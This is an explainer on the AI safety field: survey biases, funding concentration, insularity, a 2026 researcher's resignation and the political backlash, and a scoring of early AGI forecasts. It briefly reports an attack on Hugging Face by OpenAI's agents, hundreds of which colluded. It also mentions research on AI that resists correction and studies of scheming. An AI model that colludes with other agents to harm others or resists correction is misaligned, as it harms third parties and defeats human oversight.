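Self-selection can have large effects on survey results when nobody works to limit it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people who chose to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the figure for researchers in 2023. Surveys can also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

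The wording of the question matters at least as much. In the December 2024 survey, respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. The two events are nearly the same, so the 56-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion before being asked.

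Definitions of disaster vary as well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and a bad computer virus could cause nearly that much damage. Similarly, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to be given higher priority, up from 47% in 2016. But the survey question defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust and trustworthy.

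A researcher can also think extinction is possible without worrying about it much. Another survey asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread. A minority of 46%, far too large to be a fringe, were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

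### How many opinions are a thousand signatures?

A survey can show how many researchers hold an opinion, but how much evidence their agreement provides depends on whether they formed the opinion independently. If they all took it from the same book, they may all be repeating its author's mistake.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose that *n* people each make an estimate, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the average correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. Averaging the estimates then removes only as much error as averaging

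*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates would. If *r* is 0, a thousand opinions count as a thousand. If *r* is 0.1, they count as about 10, and if it is 0.5, as about 2. More people hardly help after a while, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. These values of *r* are only illustrations. Nobody has measured the correlation for opinions about AI risk, and nobody can until the outcome is known.

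Still, there are many reasons to think it is above zero. Researchers share textbooks, teachers and news, and now also the warnings of Hinton and Bengio. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts in which the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university. They may have reasoned separately, but they may well have discussed the subject with each other. The formula applies to reassurance too. The 25 members of the AAAI panel spent months discussing the subject with each other before they reported that they were sceptical.

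Open letters are harder to interpret than surveys, because organisers choose whom to approach, later signatories can see who has already signed, and the letters don't record who refused. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. The statement showed that some serious researchers were worried. But signatories did not have to estimate the risk or explain why they believed in it, so the statement cannot show how many separate lines of thought led people to sign.

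The same difficulty arises with two documents from 2026: the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, and a September paper by Hinton and Bengio with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The paper makes it harder to dismiss the worry as a campaign by outsiders, because it brings together two academics and senior people from rival companies, who have commercial reasons to disagree. But it is weaker evidence that the worry has spread, because Hinton and Bengio had been warning the public since 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly out of fear of AI. Co-authors also agree on a text together, so a paper with many names is closer to one opinion than to many.

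The AI Impacts survey is still the better guide to how widely researchers share the worry, although it is older and probably underrepresents people at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. It also shows that sharing the worry does little to produce agreement about policy. In December 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace than the present one and 34% chose a faster one.

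## How concentrated are the field's money, people and ideas today?

Many more AI researchers worry about AI safety than work on it full time. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated on the Effective Altruism Forum that the field had about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and training. He added up rough figures for the organisations he knew of, so he probably missed university researchers who study safety alongside other subjects. Even if the true number were three times as high, a single large university would employ more people.

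Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The article also reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on "navigating transformative AI". Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

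In late 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety. Its share of total spending must be smaller, but how much smaller is unknown because AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety. The foundation stopped funding several kinds of work that year. The nonprofit that runs LessWrong lost the foundation's support and had to ask readers for money.

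For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Its staff resigned in November as FTX collapsed, and some grantees never received the money they had been promised. Open Philanthropy helped some of them, but it paused most of its own new longtermist commitments while it worked out what it could still afford. The field kept growing, but it depended more than before on Moskovitz and Tuna. The main exception is the Future of Life Institute, which has its own fortune. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it coins worth about $665 million in 2021.

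Public money has since reduced this dependence. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget was not far below Coefficient Giving's yearly spending on AI, though it also covered work on crime and cyberattacks.

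The institute's money was new to the field, but some of its leaders came from the existing network. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had been at Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In the United States, Christiano became head of safety at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments needed people who already knew the subject, and there were few outside the old network.

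### How newcomers join and what counts as knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang studied this network in 2024. They examined how the community presents itself and passes on its ideas, using the concept of an "epistemic culture" from sociologists who study how different sciences establish what they know.

Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the online forums. The student takes a job building language models in order to do good, and only later notices how much one community has shaped these decisions. They then look at four places where the community has this influence.

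The first is online community-building, through career advisers such as 80,000 Hours and through forums where newcomers can publish without credentials. On LessWrong, readers vote on posts, and the votes of well-regarded members count for more, so established members have more say over what newcomers read.

Forecasts draw people into the field by making the work urgent, since a student who expects AGI in ten years has a reason to change careers now. They also give donors a probability to use when there is little data, and donors can mistake a carefully argued estimate for a finding.

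Research papers bring in people who may not share the community's fears. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which Amodei and Christiano helped write, described five technical problems, such as how to stop a machine from gaming its reward. An engineer could work on any of them without believing that AI might cause extinction. But many later papers first appeared as preprints or forum posts, and their first critics were other members of the community.

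Prize competitions pay outsiders to engage with the community's questions. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that changed its estimates of AI risk by enough. Sceptics could enter, but the fund chose the question and the measure of success. FTX collapsed before the fund could award the prize.

Ahmed and colleagues can describe how the community works, but a qualitative study can't measure how large it is or how much of the wider field it controls. They chose sites where its members gather and made no comparison with another young field, whose members might also share teachers, funders and jargon. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* therefore goes beyond this evidence when it cites the study to support the claim that a culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. The way a belief spread also can't settle whether it is true.

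The study also appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that had a strong point of view. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

### Counting papers and co-authors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 that contained at least one of their 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant.

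Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches, so three safety terms and one ethics term give 0.75. Papers that score 1 are classed as pure safety, those that score 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers.

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Random pairing would give about half, because the two sides are similar in size. The links between the fields depend on very few people. Just 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of same-side collaborations to 90.7%.

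The divide is probably real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these repeat authors as mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stay within their own group. Those two rates give exactly 83.1% overall if both researchers in every collaboration are classed as safety or ethics. The calculation therefore seems to leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to a side.

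The labels and the collaborations also come from the same papers, so two people who wrote all their papers together must receive the same label, whatever they think of the other field.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found that extinction is a minor subject in AI safety research. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential ones, then screened 2,783 candidates and kept 383.

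They sorted these papers by the kind of risk each addressed. Of the eight kinds, the most common was noise and outliers, as when a program misreads a blurred or wrongly labelled picture. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on machines that resist correction or rewrite their own code, the questions MIRI focused on.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, but their method favours that conclusion. Their search included the word "robust", which brought in a great deal of research on noisy data. They also acknowledge leaving out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints. Searching only the Alignment Forum would have given them a very different picture of the field.

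The field's apparent size thus depends on which of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's two definitions one uses. Roytburg and Miller's data, which cover safety in the broad sense, contain 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, almost nine times McAleese's headcount. But only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper in the collection.

### Why the field grew up outside the universities

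For a long time few universities wanted this research. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. American federal agencies had little interest in funding the work either, so anyone who wanted to do it full-time needed a sympathetic donor, and most such donors had ties to effective altruism.

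Independent nonprofits also have advantages over companies and universities. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Universities give researchers more freedom but move slowly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models may have changed.

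The disadvantage is that the same small circle pays for the work, does it and judges it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in mainstream venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

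A small circle of researchers may repeat other people's work or its own mistakes. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, "reinvent" existing methods. Another group of researchers compares studies of AI "scheming" with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. They warn that most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon.

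Nobody has measured whether safety researchers make more mistakes than other machine-learning researchers, who also rely heavily on preprints. But insularity may be more worrying in this field than in most, because the field gets little feedback on whether its strategies work. Campos and Schiff make this point in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, noting that some of the dangers may appear only in the future. They add that concepts that MIRI and Bostrom's institute emphasised, such as "corrigibility", are still in everyday use, although few people at either place had a background in technical AI research.

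People in the field make much the same criticism. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity and overly theoretical arguments among the field's biggest mistakes. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes one of them, Daniel Filan of METR, who said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong.

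Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, does not want a broader movement because he fears that a popular campaign would take up data centres and child safety and drop the risk of extinction. He thinks the field's best asset is its credibility as a source of expertise. Closer ties with universities would probably help that credibility. Saphra says AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and the original reason for working outside them has become much weaker.

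### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a thread on X, quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

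Coxon had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He still considered its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. But he no longer thought any company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

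Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

A company that used fear purely as marketing would hardly want a senior scientist to say it had no plan, so the exchange is good evidence that people inside Anthropic believe the warnings. It adds little evidence about whether the warnings are right, because Coxon and Hubinger had worked among people with similar views.

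Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. The Trump administration then attacked effective altruism, the movement it held responsible. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and that the *New York Post* linked Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown to effective altruism. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) also describes a White House memo, first reported by Axios, that called the movement globalist and cult-like.

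### What the accusers can show

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had been making a similar accusation for more than a year. In May 2025 he said that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic was exaggerating it and had "an agenda". That October he accused the company of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to hold back competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks and defends him. By April 2026 Sacks was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

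Sacks is partly right. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously. Some groups now pay popular video makers to cover the subject. Anthropic got early money from Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn.

The motive is harder to establish. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* argues that smaller companies could not afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants, so the leading companies would become a cartel. That could happen, and they would benefit from it. But a slowdown would also cost them money, and whether it protected them from smaller competitors would depend on which models the rules covered.

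The other side is also well funded. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Sacks has started his own committee.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, makes the most detailed accusation. It alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win a slowdown by exploiting three events: the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Coxon's resignation. Its evidence is mostly a list of connections between people, some of which can be checked.

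| The Review's assertion | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| METR, which investigated the attack, grew out of Christiano's organisation | Correct, according to Transformer |
| More than 1,200 agents colluded in the attack | METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 joined it |
| Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute | He is one of several founders, and Max Tegmark is its president |
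| Jason Crawford, who once employed an organiser of the letter, is an effective altruist | Crawford is a leader of the progress movement, which promotes technology and growth, and has written about its disagreements with effective altruists |

The Review's best evidence is the timing. *The Wall Street Journal* published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, from an account less than a week old. A lawyer at Encode AI, one of two nonprofits that had helped organise the letter, was among the first to repost the thread. Coxon clearly planned his publicity, and some advocates may have known about it beforehand. But people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first. The Review names no connection between Coxon himself and effective altruism, and it presents no message, payment or instruction showing that someone else directed him.

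Shared funding is weak evidence of a common plan in a field with so few funders. Suppose that one donor supports 60% of the field's nonprofits, and someone picks five of them at random. The chance that at least two share that donor is

1 − 0.4⁵ − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.91.

An investigator would therefore find a financial link about nine times out of ten, even if the five had never spoken to each other. The 60% is only an illustration. Including friendships, former jobs and forum accounts raises the chance of finding some connection further.

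The same method would also link the accusers to MIRI. Peter Thiel, MIRI's first big donor and DeepMind's first major investor, co-founded The Stanford Review as a student. Sacks edited it and later worked with Thiel at PayPal. These ties don't show that the newspaper represents MIRI's views.

People who signed the letter also had other reasons to sign. According to Insider.gr, they included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his counterpart at Meta. Neither depends on grants from Coefficient Giving. A real attack by OpenAI's own agents had also alarmed many signers.

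The funders still matter, because a donor who supplies half the money influences which questions researchers study and which organisations survive, even without telling anyone what to write. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates' warnings were not intended to help AI companies. But he thought many advocates were "too cozy" with those companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

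### The replies

The White House memo also accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", apparently because some of them pay for more humane treatment of farmed shrimp. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Peter Singer responds by citing the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell reports that donors have directed more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, which by its own estimate will save over 340,000 lives. Singer is defending his own legacy, since his work as a philosopher inspired the movement.

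Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since global health has received much more money for years. This fairly answers the charge about shrimp, but it does not address how concentrated AI safety is. The field is small, so effective altruists can supply much of its money while spending most of their own on other causes.

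Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Khaleej Times also quotes him saying that the movement is now large enough to be "really influencing the world".

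## How accurate were the early thinkers' predictions?

The founders of AI safety attracted money and recruits partly through their predictions. They published many of these with dates, some of which have passed.

### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast properly unless it includes a date, a claim that other people can check and a probability. For example, "There is a 70% chance that a computer will beat the world chess champion by the end of 1997" includes all three, unlike "AI will change everything."

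The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

score = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecaster's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. On average, exaggeration makes the score worse. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% instead, she can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

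A single good score may be luck, so researchers average a forecaster's scores over many questions. Most early forecasts about AI gave no probability, so readers can only mark them right, wrong or unresolved.

People also tend to remember only the successful predictions. Suppose 200 futurists each predict that some invention will arrive in a randomly chosen year from 2001 to 2050. If it arrives in that period, about four will have named the right year. Journalists will ask those four about their methods, and hardly anyone will remember the other 196.

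### Four forecasters

This table gives the main forecasts of four early thinkers and how they stand in October 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a supercomputer matches the brain's computing power by 2010, a personal computer by 2030 | 1988 | Right, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Yudkowsky: advanced nanotechnology by 2010 | 1999 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys as much computing power as a brain by 2023 | 2001 | Wrong, on his own estimate of the brain |
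| Yudkowsky: his institute's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020 | 2001 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes a strict Turing test by 2029 | 2002 | Unresolved |
| Yudkowsky: a small team with modest computers sets off an intelligence explosion | 2008 | Unresolved, but looks wrong |
| Legg: the fastest computer does 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 | 2009 | Wrong by about two years |
| Legg: even odds of human-level AI by 2028 | 2011 | Unresolved |
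| Legg: an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 | 2011 | Wrong by two or three years |

Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^13 calculations per second, a speed supercomputers passed in the early 2000s. Shane Legg's blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) reports that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could roughly match it by the end of 2009. Moravec had expected personal computers to take twenty years longer, though he had in mind a $1,000 machine and this one cost more. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2010 as Moravec's date for AI itself. That date was wrong as a forecast of human-level AI, because fast computers were no use for this until people knew how to train programs on them.

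Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, was much higher than Moravec's. A $1,600 graphics card from late 2022 did about 10^14 ordinary calculations per second, or about 10^15 at very low precision, so his forecast for 2023 was too optimistic by a factor of between ten and a few hundred. With Moravec's estimate, the forecast would have come true years early. Neuroscientists have not settled which estimate is better, so the claim that a computer is "as powerful as a brain" can hardly be checked.

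Kurzweil's best-known dated prediction is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges chat by text and try to tell a machine from a person. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on the prediction. Their rules require three judges to spend two hours each with every candidate, and the machine has to fool at least two of them. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted only five minutes.

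Accuracy scores also depend on who assigns them. Kurzweil reviewed his own forecasts for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. His 1999 book included the forecast that by 2009 people would produce most text by speaking to a computer. Volunteers on LessWrong later assessed the book's forecasts for that year and judged fewer than half correct.

Legg wrote in his 2009 post that for ten years he had predicted that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. When he worked out his beliefs more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely single year, but the average was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the median normally falls between the most likely year and the average, so his median, the year by which he gave even odds, was probably 2026 or 2027. In the 2011 LessWrong interview, he gave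 even odds by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050.

Carl Shulman, one of Richard Ngo's eleven founders, objected in a comment on the post that if Legg was so sure of an 18-year window, he needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both AI and neuroscience gave similar dates, but admitted there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked. According to AI Impacts, the median year by which the 37 people in the interview series Legg joined in 2011 gave AGI a 50% chance was 2035.

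Legg also predicted that when human-level AI arrived, "sceptics will deny that it's happened". He may be right, and such a dispute would make his main forecast harder to check. He still gives even odds by 2028, but now for what he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also match the greatest scientists and composers, three to six years later (The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). If minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and full AGI in 2033, people could argue about which one he meant in 2009.

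His reasoning can be judged sooner than his predicted date. He guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) or similar methods would produce learned models good enough to do the job of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. None of the methods he listed led to today's language models, but he was right that the advances would come from large learned networks, which few researchers were working on at the time. He was less accurate in saying that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore", since the models that followed needed enormous amounts of it.

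At the end of 2011 he expected a proto-AGI within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could chat, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

### Yudkowsky's dates

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected many of Eliezer Yudkowsky's old forecasts to argue against deferring to him. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) starts with the years when Yudkowsky was about twenty and still wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible. In a 1999 essay Yudkowsky wrote of nanotechnology, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". By 2001 he expected his institute's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

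Yudkowsky was just as confident about the tools. The institute's documentation for Flare, the programming language he had shown Ben Goertzel, said it would solve problems that no other language realistically could. In 2005, several years after he began to worry about dangerous AI, he was still recruiting a very small team of brilliant programmers to build an AI based on his own theory of intelligence.

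Yudkowsky made his later forecast in a long debate with Robin Hanson that began in 2008. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would add a few deep insights to the published science and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Hanson suggested this implied that the economy would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said this "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage, after the AI had developed nanotechnology. He expected that reaching the critical point would take some years.

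Garfinkel regards even the milder version as extreme and thinks Yudkowsky gave weak reasons for it. One was that the design of a mind cannot be very complicated, because the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte. But a short program may need a huge amount of computing power to learn anything. Hanson argued that Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and "content", meaning knowledge or data, and the scaling of language models has supported his view. Hanson did not foresee deep learning either. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

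So far, the most capable systems have come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, and those systems have improved over years rather than days. A small team could still discover something that makes large data centres unnecessary.

### Nanotechnology as a test

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. The Extropians discussed assemblers alongside superintelligence, so nanotechnology is a way to check whether they had good judgement about technology in general or happened to be right about one case.

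Nobody has built an assembler. In his essay, Yudkowsky explained why he expected one in 2010. He recalled a graph of the smallest object that people could manipulate, and the trend reached single atoms in about 2035. He set this aside because IBM researchers had already spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms, and other results kept arriving. He believed that Drexler was then predicting 2013, and he guessed an earlier date. The trend he rejected has held up better than either man's date.

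Established chemists were more sceptical. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that an assembler could never work because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler disputed this, and nobody has proved that assemblers are impossible. But the sceptics were more accurate than the Extropians about the date.

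With AI, by contrast, many established researchers expected much slower progress than has occurred. Enthusiasts made much the same argument for both technologies. They said that the laws of physics allow the technology, that early demonstrations work, and that the last stage will be sudden because the machines will help build their successors. Such reasoning can identify a possible technology, but it gives little guidance on when it will arrive.

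One likely reason for the difference is that each improvement in machine learning could make translation, search or advertising better, so companies paid for the next one. A partly developed assembler, by contrast, is worth very little. Few people in the 1990s predicted that this would matter so much. Two technologies are also too few to measure anyone's general judgement.

### The argument over deference

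Garfinkel wrote his post after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an April 2022 essay that treated human extinction from AI as practically certain. Garfinkel thought many people, especially newcomers, were frightened because Yudkowsky was, rather than because of his arguments. Garfinkel himself put the risk this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's probability no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

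Garfinkel objected to Yudkowsky's confidence as well as the dates he got wrong. Yudkowsky recalled that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, when his case still relied heavily on a sudden intelligence explosion. Many researchers have since come to doubt that premise. Garfinkel also found no sign that Yudkowsky had learned from his failed forecasts. Yudkowsky has written about his early mistakes, but mainly about why he took so long to see the danger of AI.

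Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He justified including a forecast Yudkowsky made at twenty because Yudkowsky was predicting then, as he does now, that a new technology would soon destroy humanity, and because he had founded an institute partly because of that forecast.

Ngo replied that the post was much too strong. He argued that people who never make bold claims have no failures to find, and that for someone who opens up a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for that and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. He also cited effective altruists' strong move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as a point in Yudkowsky's favour. That is weak evidence, because many of them had learned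 about the subject from Yudkowsky or people he had influenced.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought that the exact probability of extinction from AI matters a great deal to anyone deciding how to spend money. Preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity, for example, has lasting value only if AI does not wipe it out anyway. Half of that value remains if the chance of extinction from AI is 50%, but only a ten-thousandth remains if it is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky.

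Ngo answered with his own hypothetical calculation, in which Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research and Ngo is 10% sure. If a donor halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, then gives it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure 70%, the result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. That is twice Ngo's figure, a difference he considered small compared with the other uncertainties about such grants. Shah thought that doubling a share of the budget was a big change.

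In later reflections under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he had not defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's views well enough. He still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. That person may be attached to the idea, and may have been early only because he was too easily convinced.

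The failed forecasts are a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities, but they don't justify ignoring his arguments, which other people can examine for themselves.

### How conventional forecasters did

The early thinkers' predictions should also be compared with those of people who used more orthodox methods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the other 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four months they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other.

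The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The two groups hardly moved closer after months of structured argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had given to what actually happened.

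| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives the superforecasters an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But the four results were not independent surprises, because they all came from the same improvement in language models.

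Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

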